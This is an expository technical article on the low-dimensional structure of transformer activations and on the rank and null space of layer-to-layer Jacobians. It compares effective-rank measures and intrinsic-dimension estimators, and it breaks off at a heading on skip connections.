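# Low-dimensional structure of neural network representations and the rank of their Jacobians

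## Jacobians, rank and null space

Each layer of an artificial neural network takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and in a large language model it has thousands of entries. Across many inputs, however, activations vary mostly along a few directions. Later layers also respond strongly to changes in an activation along only a few directions. The evidence for the first pattern is older, and the review *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) cites work in which transformer activations were more concentrated in a few dimensions than the weights were. The evidence for the second is newer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found a very steep concentration of the response in a few directions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model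 from Meta.

These findings concern different objects, although both use the linear-algebra term "rank". The spread of activations depends on the data fed to the network. The response of later layers concerns what would happen if an activation changed, including in ways that no data ever produce.

### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last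 layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

The coordinate axes of the stream are not special. If someone rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so it makes more sense to talk about directions than about single coordinates. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier outputs this way.

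### The Jacobian

Take an activation h with n coordinates and some later vector y with m coordinates, say the activation ten layers on, or the logits. With the weights and the rest of the text fixed, y is a function of h, which we can write as y = F(h). This function is usually complicated and curved. For a small displacement v, though, it is nearly linear:

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + Jv

Here J is the Jacobian, the m × n matrix of first derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which yᵢ changes as hⱼ changes. This arrangement, with rows for outputs and columns for inputs, is the "numerator layout" of *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018); some texts use the transpose. J is the best local linear description of the later layers because it is the only matrix for which the approximation error, divided by the length of v, goes to zero as v shrinks. If F is smooth, halving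 v halves Jv but cuts the error to about a quarter.

A steering vector v is a vector added to an activation while the network runs, in order to change the network's behaviour. The Jacobian matters for steering mainly because it gives the vector's first-order effect on y, which is Jv. The main limit is that useful steering vectors are often not small, so this approximation can be inaccurate. For example, if y = h₁² and h₁ = 0, the derivative is zero, but adding 3 to h₁ changes y by 9. A zero in a Jacobian therefore rules out a first-order effect at one point, but it rules out any effect at all only where F is linear.

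The Jacobian also changes with the input, because a curved function has different slopes in different places. A language model therefore has a separate Jacobian from layer 10 to layer 20 for each text and each choice of token positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes 768 Jacobians in each of four language models, all from the middle block to the last.

When F runs through several layers, the chain rule gives the cumulative Jacobian as a product of single-layer ones. For layers 3, 4 and 5 it is

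J = J₅ J₄ J₃

with the rightmost matrix acting first and each matrix evaluated at the activation the network actually reaches. In a residual stream the factors have a particular form. A layer adds some g(h) to h, so at a single token position its Jacobian is I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G is the derivative of g. A layer that added nothing would pass every direction through untouched. To wipe out a direction v, the layer has to satisfy Gv = −v, which is the clearing that Elhage and colleagues described, now written in derivatives. So the residual design on its own gives no reason to expect few surviving directions. If anything it pulls the other way.

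### Singular values, rank and null space

The singular value decomposition is the tool for seeing what a matrix does to different directions. For any real matrix J it supplies a set of mutually perpendicular input directions a₁, a₂, … and a matching set of mutually perpendicular output directions b₁, b₂, …, all of length one, such that

J aᵢ = σᵢ bᵢ

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, and each is a stretching factor. Picture a small ball of possible displacements around an activation. The Jacobian turns it into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are proportional to the lengths of its axes. For a general displacement v the squared size of the effect is

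|Jv|² = σ₁²(a₁·v)² + σ₂²(a₂·v)² + …

so what counts is how much of v lies along strongly stretched directions. The span of the input directions with the largest singular values is the sensitive subspace.

The rank of J is the number of its non-zero singular values, and the null space of J is the set of all v with Jv = 0. By the rank–nullity theorem, the rank plus the dimension of the null space equals n, the number of input coordinates (Boston University, *SVD* course notes). This holds because each of the n input directions in the decomposition adds one to the rank if its stretching factor is non-zero, and one dimension to the null space otherwise.

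A Jacobian with fewer rows than columns always has nonzero vectors in its null space. For example, a classifier that turns a 512-dimensional activation into 10 scores has a Jacobian with 10 rows, so its rank is at most 10 and its null space has at least 502 dimensions, whatever the weights are. A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its activations, so the null space of its unembedding can contain only the zero vector. The rank of the product J₅J₄J₃ is at most the smallest rank among the three, and if J₃ maps a direction exactly to zero, the product does too.

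### A toy example with three coordinates

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, (h₁, h₂, h₃). Across the data, h₁ and h₂ vary independently and h₃ is always zero. The next layer computes y = h₁ + h₃, so its Jacobian is the single row (1, 0, 1).

| Coordinate | Varies on the data? | Read by the next layer? | Change in y from adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | yes | 5 |
| h₂ | yes | no | 0 |
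| h₃ | no | yes | 5 |

Directions without variance are not the same as the null space of the Jacobian, and in this example the two share only the zero vector. The directions without variance form a line, the multiples of (0, 0, 1). The Jacobian has rank 1, so its null space has dimension 3 − 1 = 2 and is the plane spanned by (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Someone who looked only at the data would therefore drop h₃ and keep h₁ and h₂, but if they looked only at the Jacobian they would drop h₂.

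A null space need not align with unused coordinates. For example, adding the vector (1, 0, −1) increases h₁, which the next layer uses, and moves h₃ to a value that never occurs on the data, but y does not change because the two changes cancel.

The covariance matrix C of the activations, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together, makes the separation precise. For a linear layer, the covariance of the output is JCJᵀ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, so the output varies only if the activations vary in directions the layer is sensitive to. In the example, h₃ is zero on all the data, so the variance of y equals the variance of h₁ whatever the coefficient on h₃. A layer computing y = h₁ − 7h₃ would give the same output on every data point, and only an intervention that changes h₃ would reveal the difference. Ordinary training would not distinguish the two layers either,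 because the gradient for the coefficient on h₃ is proportional to h₃. The coefficient therefore keeps its initial value unless it is reduced by weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights.

### Why exact rank is rarely the useful number

The zeros in the toy example are exact by construction, but trained matrices almost never have exact zeros. A square matrix falls short of full rank only when its determinant is exactly zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries, so the matrices that satisfy this condition form a surface with no volume in the space of all matrices, and a matrix with random real entries lies on that surface with probability zero.

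*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) gives this explanation for a pattern in 679 real networks, from the wiring of a fly's brain to social and ecological networks. The rank was often comparable to the number of nodes, but the singular values fell quickly, and the stable rank (defined below) was generally under 10% of the number of nodes. These networks are not trained language models, but the reasoning carries over reasonably well, because a neural network starts from random weights and nothing in particular makes noisy updates end exactly on the surface. The argument is about typical cases, and some designs do produce exact zeros: an output narrower than the input, a unit whose slope is zero for all negative inputs, or a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the coordinates.

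Rounding also makes it hard to tell zero singular values from small ones. 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about one part in ten million, so if a computed singular value is smaller than the largest one by more than that factor, we can't tell whether the true value is zero. In practice, we can replace the null space with the near-null space, which is the span of the input directions whose singular values fall below a stated threshold. Moving along it has a small but nonzero first-order effect, so a large enough movement can still change the output noticeably.

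A full-rank matrix may do a job that needs far fewer dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) studies "translators", matrices trained so that a model's output layer can decode its intermediate activations. In GPT-2 Small, the part of a translator that differs from the identity kept a numerical rank near the full dimension throughout training, and its best rank-64 approximation held only 59% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). Cutting the full-rank translator to rank 64 after training raised the final-layer error, a divergence between predicted distributions, by 54%, but a translator trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank one. The paper's explanation resembles the h₃ example. Two matrices can differ greatly and still give nearly the same predictions, because they need to agree only on activations that the model produces, and only in ways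 that affect the readout. Much of the full rank may therefore reflect behaviour that the data did not constrain.

### Five ways to count effective dimensions

An effective rank measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's spectrum, whereas rank counts every non-zero singular value equally. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli pointed out that rank gives the number of dimensions a matrix retains but not how strongly it stretches them. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them and define the effective rank as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the results. It equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one singular value dominates. They give the example of a two-dimensional Gaussian with highly correlated coordinates, whose covariance matrix has rank two but an effective rank only slightly above one.

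Other authors use formulas that give noticeably different results, for example for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count above a threshold | number of σᵢ greater than 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy of the singular values | exp(−∑ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / ∑σⱼ | about 88 |
| Entropy of their squares | exp(−∑ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / ∑σⱼ² | about 20 |
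| Participation ratio of the squares | (∑σᵢ²)² / ∑σᵢ⁴ | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | ∑σᵢ² / σ₁² | about 2 |

All five describe the same matrix, and most of the gap between them comes from squaring the singular values. The large singular value makes up 10/109 of the plain sum, about 9%, but 100/199 of the sum of squares, just over half. The rest of the gap comes from how heavily each formula weights the larger shares.

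Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, show that the usual measures belong to one family, (∑pᵢˢ)^(1/(1 − s)), where pᵢ are the shares and s is a chosen order. As s approaches 1, this becomes the exponential of the entropy, and at s = 2 it is the participation ratio. As s grows without limit, only the largest share counts, which gives the stable rank if the shares are computed from squared singular values. Smaller values of s give more weight to the minor singular values. When the non-zero singular values are all equal, every measure in the family equals the true rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy for the same set of shares.

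The better measure depends on what someone wants to do with the matrix. A unit steering vector has a squared effect of 100 along a₁ and 1 along any of the other 99 directions. For a person choosing where to push, this matrix has one outstanding direction, and a stable rank of 2 is a fair description. For a unit vector chosen at random from the 100 dimensions, the average squared effect is 199/100, or 1.99, of which 1.00 comes through a₁ and 0.99 through the other 99 directions together. Ignoring those 99 directions would be a mistake when the disturbances are random, because they supply about half of the effect. The threshold count, in turn, depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The near-null space is empty at 1% of the maximum and has 99 dimensions at 20%.

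Published papers use nearly all of these measures. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, apply Roy and Vetterli's entropy to activations. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) applies the stable rank to activations too, on the grounds that exact rank is too sensitive to small perturbations and numerical noise. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper about the structure of conscious experience, applies the participation ratio to Jacobians. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* also measures Jacobians, using the entropy of the squares. Because the measures differ, an effective rank of 20 in one paper and 4 in another may describe identical spectra.

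*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports an effective rank of 6.7 for the cumulative Jacobian of Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that of 4,096 input directions "only about seven survive end-to-end". The Jacobian is very strongly concentrated in a few directions, but effective rank does not count how many directions survive. In the example above, it is 20 for a matrix in which all 100 directions survive, 99 of them with their length unchanged.

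The same formulas can be applied to activations, using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. These eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data matrix (the table of activations with the mean subtracted), so an entropy computed from them already includes the squaring. None of these counts reflects curvature in the cloud of activations. For example, points spread around a circle have variance in two dimensions, but a single angle locates each point. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, and it can be much lower than the effective rank.

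### Jacobians with respect to weights

Here, "Jacobian" on its own means the derivative of a later activation or output with respect to an earlier activation, with the weights fixed. Two other matrices that are also called Jacobians are often described as low-rank, but results about them do not automatically apply to this one. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, study the Jacobian of a network's outputs with respect to its weights, stacked over a whole training set. For an image classifier trained on 9,999 pictures in three classes, they found tens of large singular values out of about 30,000. The large values correspond to combinations of outputs that training can change quickly. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, differentiate the final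 weights with respect to the initial weights, through all of training. That matrix is not low-rank. In a small network, about 3,000 of its 4,810 singular values lie extremely close to 1, because most perturbations of the initial weights pass through training unchanged. The matrix minus the identity, which represents what training alters, is comparatively low-dimensional. The unaltered weight directions resemble h₃ in one respect. Perturbing the trained weights along them had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary test images but changed predictions on white noise, which the network had never seen in training.

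## How many dimensions activations occupy

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, but its activations do not vary independently along all of them. Researchers use two families of methods to count the dimensions the activations occupy, and the results for one model can differ by a factor of 100. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a flat subspace that contains most of the variance. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the intrinsic dimension, also called the local dimension. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to the methods' assumptions, since PCA requires the data to lie near one flat subspace and nearest-neighbour methods allow the data to curve.

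PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. With the eigenvalues in descending order, the first k directions hold a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / ∑λᵢ of the variance, and no other k-dimensional subspace holds more. Researchers can report the smallest k that reaches a chosen share, or compute an effective rank from the eigenvalues. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) does both, using a 99% cutoff for the first and the participation ratio for the second. It also includes a nearest-neighbour estimate because that describes a different property.

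### Local dimension from two distances

The simplest nearest-neighbour estimator is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each activation, it uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other activations. It works because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the dth power of its radius, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2 on a line and by 4 on a plane.

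Suppose the activations are evenly scattered around a given point, at least as far as the second neighbour. Once we know r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within the smaller radius r₂/x is the ratio of the two volumes, which is 1/xᵈ. If μ = r₂/r₁, this gives

P(μ ≥ x) = x⁻ᵈ

The density of the points has cancelled, so it doesn't matter how crowded the neighbourhood is. It follows that log μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging log μ over n activations therefore estimates 1/d, and

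d ≈ n / ∑ log μᵢ

For data with an intrinsic dimension of 10, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than its nearest. For a dimension of 20 it is only about 5% farther, and for 1,000 only 0.1%. The TwoNN estimate therefore depends on small differences between distances, which noise can easily disturb. Noise usually spreads over all the coordinates, so if the nearest neighbours are closer together than the noise level, TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise.

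GRIDE (2022) generalises TwoNN by comparing the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives the distribution of the ratio of distances for any pair of neighbours, which reduces to the formula above for the first and second. According to the thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), GRIDE is more stable than TwoNN once the neighbourhood is larger than the noise. An older maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), by Levina and Bickel, compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all closer ones.

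### The profile across layers

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) traces this line of work to Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who studied image classifiers. They found that the estimated dimension of the activations rose in the early layers and fell towards the output, and that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to generalise better. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found that the dimension also rose and then fell in transformers trained on proteins and images. Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported a peak in the middle layers of language models and interpreted it as a phase in which the model builds abstract linguistic information.

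The peak is low compared with the width of the stream. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text. The TwoNN estimate peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, or 1.0% to 2.8% of the width, and the MLE estimate between 23.1 and 29.8. The MLE estimate fell to between 11 and 17 by the final layer. These models are small and old by current standards, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) found dimensions of around 10 in OPT models with up to 6.7 billion. In both studies, the estimate barely changed with model width. This may be because the dimension comes largely from the text, which was the same for every model.

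Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise in early layers cannot be a rise in the true dimension. In the definition they use, a cloud has dimension d at a point if the share of activations within distance r of it shrinks like rᵈ as r goes to zero. Most standard layers stretch distances by at most some factor L (attention needs separate treatment), so everything within r of a point lands within Lr of its image. The ball of radius Lr around the image therefore holds at least as large a share of the activations as the original ball did, so d cannot rise. In language models, the possible inputs are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the possible activations form a countable set, which has dimension zero at every layer.

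Dimension estimates rose in early layers when Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They found that near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratio of their distances towards one and raises the estimate. If a point's first two neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the estimated dimension is about 10. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, and the estimate doubles. Multiplying both distances by the same factor would change nothing, so the growth of activations with depth does not by itself explain the rise. The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues rose and fell in much the same way as the estimates, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how variance spreads over linear directions.

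Their proof is a good reason not to treat the estimates as the literal dimension of a surface, but it concerns infinitely small distances, which no sample can measure. If 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, neighbours are about a millimetre apart, so the ribbon looks like a line. A layer that stretches the width to one metre produces a square, and the estimate rises from about 1 to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 both before and after. The estimate counts the directions that are noticeable at the spacing of the sample, so a change in it reflects which directions the layer stretched.

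Osman and colleagues showed that the spacing of activations depends on the choice of text. They collected 10,000 passages ending in a noun and varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000. Activations for the same final word cluster together, so GRIDE with a small neighbourhood measures how one word's activations vary across contexts. When the neighbourhood is larger than the number of samples per word, GRIDE measures how different words are arranged. In all eight models they tested, this switch started when the number of distinct words reached N/k, where N is the sample size and k the neighbourhood size.

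This can reverse a conclusion, as it did for nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. At k = 128, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, or roughly 4 samples per noun and 230 per preposition, so the noun estimate measured the arrangement of many different nouns, while the preposition estimate measured variation within single prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The peak in the middle layers appeared at every neighbourhood size, which makes it more credible than most comparisons between kinds of text. A second, sharper peak in late layers appeared only near the switch, and Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact.

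### Linear dimension and disagreement between the measures

Linear measures can give much larger numbers than local ones. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found a local dimension of order 10 and a linear dimension of order 1,000. Only the linear dimension grew in proportion to the model's width.

*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) reports a much stronger linear concentration. In six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters, 30 principal components held 40% to 90% of the variance, depending on the model and task. These results are compatible with a linear dimension of 1,000 because the last few percent of the variance can be spread over many directions. If 30 directions hold 90%, reaching 99% may still take hundreds more. Lee and Vijayan also used different prompts,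 which were lists of word pairs, such as countries and capitals, in a fixed question-and-answer format. Part of the variance in such a sample separates questions, answers and punctuation, which takes only a few directions.

The local and linear measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models short sentences about plans with near or distant deadlines. They report that local dimension fell with depth in five of the models while global effective rank, computed with Roy and Vetterli's formula, rose. The table gives the average TwoNN dimension in each third of the network for near deadlines stated in the text, and the rank correlation between dimension and depth.

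| Model | First third | Middle third | Final third | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | 13.1 | 11.9 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6 | 12.9 | 11.6 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 10.5 | 10.4 | −0.35 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.5 | 9.5 | 10.4 | −0.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 15.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | −0.73 |

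The fall is clear in at most four models, because Qwen3-14B's profile is essentially flat. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the older rise-and-fall profile. Even so, the spread of variance grew while several of the nearest-neighbour estimates shrank, which casts doubt on Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that such estimates track the spread. It does not refute the suggestion, because the two studies used different text and different entropy formulas.

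The way linear dimension changes across layers also varies between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the components needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance. BERT, Gemma and Llama models had similar profiles, but GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models showed the opposite trend in their middle layers.

### How a cloud can be locally thin and globally wide

For points on a circle, the local dimension is 1 and the linear dimension is 2, but the gap can be far larger. Take a curve with 1,000 coordinates

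(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 500t, sin 500t)

and let t run evenly around the circle. One number locates every point, so the local dimension is 1. But all 1,000 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so PCA needs 990 components to reach 99% of the variance. Clusters can have the same effect. If each word has its own ten-dimensional cloud and the clouds point in different directions, the local dimension is 10 however many directions they span together.

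Superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, is another way to get this combination. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length one have a dot product of around 1/64 in magnitude. Suppose a model assigns a random direction to each of 100,000 features, and ten of them are active at strength 1. The dot product of the activation with one active feature's direction is that feature's strength plus interference from the other nine, typically about √9/64, or 0.05. With 10,000 features active, the interference would be about 1.6, which is larger than the feature's own strength. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

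In this picture, changing the strengths of the ten active features moves the activation in ten dimensions. Other texts activate other features, and all the feature directions together span the whole stream. We'd then expect a local dimension near 10 and a linear dimension in the thousands, provided the sample contains enough neighbours with the same active features. The match is weak evidence for superposition, though, because the winding curve produces the same pattern without any features.

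PCA is poorly suited to finding sparse features. A feature that is active at strength 1 in one text out of 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, while one that is active at the same strength in half of the texts has a variance of 0.25. The leading components therefore mainly capture common features, and rare ones share the low-variance components. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) cites a related result by Elhage and colleagues (2022), who found that important, frequently active features in simple models tend to have their own principal components and to stay out of superposition with sparse features. The 2024 paper's own experiments on Llama 2 indicate that some layers may not use the residual stream's full capacity, but the paper leaves open which model of superposition would fit these results.

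### Outlier coordinates and small samples

In many trained transformers, a handful of residual stream coordinates take values far larger than the rest, although nothing in the design of the residual stream favours particular coordinates. These can dominate any measure based on variance. Suppose that 4,095 independent coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 200. The large coordinate accounts for 91% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.2. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which does not square the singular values, is over 3,300.

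Gupta and Shenk found this pattern in most of their models. In the middle layers, the participation ratio and stable rank were close to one, even though local dimension was around 10 and effective rank was rising. They did not trace this to particular coordinates, and it could also happen if the average activation was left in the matrix, where it counts as one very strong direction. Lee and Vijayan subtracted the mean and scaled every activation to length one before applying PCA. These steps stop a few very long activations from dominating, but they do not remove a coordinate that is large and variable across many tokens.

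Small samples limit the dimension that linear measures can detect. After the mean is subtracted, m activations span at most m − 1 dimensions, so one activation from each of 200 prompts gives a rank of at most 199, whatever the model's width. The same limit applies to rank estimates from activation covariance in steering studies. Small samples also make the participation ratio too low, well before it reaches this limit. For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, the true participation ratio is 4,096, but a sample of m activations gives about 4,096m/(4,096 + m), which is roughly 190 for 200 activations and 1,250 for 1,800. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a corrected estimator, whose result did not depend on sample size when tested on activations from a language model.

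This bias could also distort comparisons between models. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the effective rank of feedforward activations, as a share of their width, was lower in larger models. If the sample is small relative to the width, part of that decline would result from the greater width alone. Tokens from one passage are far from independent, so the token count overstates the effective sample size.

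Nearest-neighbour estimators have a worse problem, because they underestimate the dimension when it is high. They assume that points are scattered evenly over the distance between neighbours, and this assumption fails when neighbours are far apart. In 20 dimensions, neighbours usually are far apart, since halving the distance between them takes about a million times as many points. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and MLE on artificial data of known dimension and found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension increases. Mabrok's peak of 19 to 22 may therefore be too low even at the scale of the sample.

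Activations also occupy few dimensions when the prompts vary little. Some of Gupta and Shenk's sentences were incomplete, averaging about three words. This set had 7,064 entries but only 711 distinct openings, and one of them, "The individual is", occurred 584 times. The local dimension in the Qwen models was about 2 at every depth for these openings, and it rose to between 12 and 14 when the sentences continued with an activity. Gupta and Shenk attribute the increase to the time horizon implied by the activity, but the continuations also made the sentences longer and more varied, which would raise the estimate anyway.

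### Attention outputs and the use of low-variance directions

Researchers can also measure what each part of a layer adds to the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that attention outputs are much more concentrated than those of the feedforward (MLP) parts. About 75% of the singular values of the attention outputs exceeded 1% of the largest, compared with 100% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The paper attributes much of the concentration to the output projection, the matrix that combines the attention heads and writes the result to the stream. The heads' subspaces overlap, so together they cover fewer dimensions than the sum of their sizes.

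Attention can raise the effective rank of the residual stream even when its output has few dimensions, if it adds variance in directions where the stream had little. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) recorded the stream before and after each part of a layer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer the paper identifies as a bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. The confidence intervals are wide (1.3% to 10.6% for attention), but both effects had the same direction in both models on all three datasets.

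*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* also measured how many dimensions matter for prediction. Deleting an output entirely raises the model's loss, and the paper counted how many dimensions had to be restored to undo 99% of that increase. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions, MLP outputs 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The residual stream needed that many even though 99% is a lenient target for it, since deleting it leaves the model with nothing to predict from. So even if a few directions hold most of the variance, the model may need nearly all the others to predict well.

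Conversely, some directions with a lot of variance have little effect. From their 30 leading components, Lee and Vijayan picked the three along which a linear formula best predicted the activation of the answer and the three along which it did worst. They then changed activations by equal amounts along each set. In three models, changes along the best-predicted components altered the model's answer in 96% to 100% of trials, and changes along the worst-predicted ones did so in 1% to 25%. The contrast was less consistent in Gemma 3 27B. On two tasks the rates were about 70% for the best-predicted components and at most 2% for the worst-predicted ones, but on the third they were 9% and 6%.

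## How sensitivity narrows from layer to layer

If a layer's activations occupy few dimensions, we can infer a low-rank Jacobian only if inputs that no text would produce also end up in those same dimensions.

### When low-dimensional outputs force a low rank

If a function y = F(h) maps every input in a small n-dimensional ball around an activation h to a smooth k-dimensional surface, its Jacobian J at h has rank at most k. Moving h in any direction v moves y along the surface, so Jv must be tangent to it, and the tangent directions at a point span only k dimensions. Similarly, if F is linear on a ball of radius r and the outputs lie only within a distance ε of a k-dimensional plane, at most k singular values of J can exceed ε/r.

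If only the activations from real texts land on the surface, the conclusion does not follow. For example, suppose these activations lie on a two-dimensional plane in a 4,096-dimensional stream. A layer that changes nothing keeps them on the plane, but its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which has rank 4,096. Another layer could preserve the two directions of the plane and multiply the other 4,094 by 0.001. Both layers give the same outputs for every real text, but the second layer's Jacobian has a near-null space of 4,094 dimensions.

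*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) shows that a smooth function whose Jacobian has rank at most r maps any surface of data to outputs with at most r dimensions. Low-dimensional activations are much weaker evidence that the Jacobian has low rank. If the local dimension is between 10 and 30, more than 4,000 directions in a stream of this width lead away from the data, and the Jacobian has a large near-null space only if later layers contract most of them.

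### How small differences in gain compound

The Jacobian from the input to a given layer is the product of the Jacobians of the layers up to that point. A product's rank never exceeds that of any factor, so the Jacobian's rank can only stay the same or fall with depth. Feng and colleagues called this the principle of rank diminishing.

They tested the principle on image classifiers. Computing a full Jacobian for part of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, would have taken over 150 GB of memory and several days for a single image, so they differentiated with respect to a small patch of the image and counted the resulting Jacobian's singular values above a threshold. The count fell with depth in convolutional networks, MLP-based networks and vision transformers. The final features could also be compressed, but by very different amounts. ResNet-50 needed 131 of 2,048 principal components to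 keep 95% of its accuracy, and the small transformer ViT-T needed 109 of 192.

The rule that a product's rank cannot exceed the rank of any factor explains little about language models on its own, because a product of full-rank square matrices has full rank. Effective rank does not obey this rule. If one layer multiplies two directions by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies the same directions by 1 and 10, their product multiplies both by 10. The effective rank, computed from the entropy of the squared singular values, then rises from about 1.06 for each layer to 2 for the product.

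Effective rank usually falls because differences in gain compound. If every layer multiplies one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.9, then after 32 layers the first has grown by a factor of 342 and the second has shrunk to 3.4% of its original size. The ratio between them is about 10,000, although each layer's gains differ by a factor of only 1.33. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* describes this kind of growth with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of a singular value divided by the number of layers. In this example, the exponents are 0.18 and −0.11.

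Suppose a whole stream has 4,096 directions, with gains spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.9 and 1.2. The effective rank is then about 4,040 for one layer and about 600 for 32 layers together. A fall to single digits therefore requires something more, such as a few directions with much larger gains than the rest.

The example assumes that every layer stretches the same directions. When the directions differ between layers, the gains partly cancel, but rarely completely. Feng and colleagues apply a theorem about products of random matrices, which assumes that each layer's Jacobian is an independent draw from the same distribution. Under mild conditions, most singular values shrink exponentially relative to the largest as layers accumulate, and for Gaussian matrices all the others do. The theorem applies to infinitely deep networks, and the layers of a trained model are neither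 independent nor identically distributed, so the result shows a tendency but can't be used to calculate a number for 32 layers.

The same accumulation affects the model's predictions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how far an intervention moves the predicted distribution. They find that every later layer's stretching contributes to the effect of an intervention at an early layer, and that the unevenness of the individual layers' stretching sets an upper limit on how uneven the total can be.

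### Skip connections and normalisation

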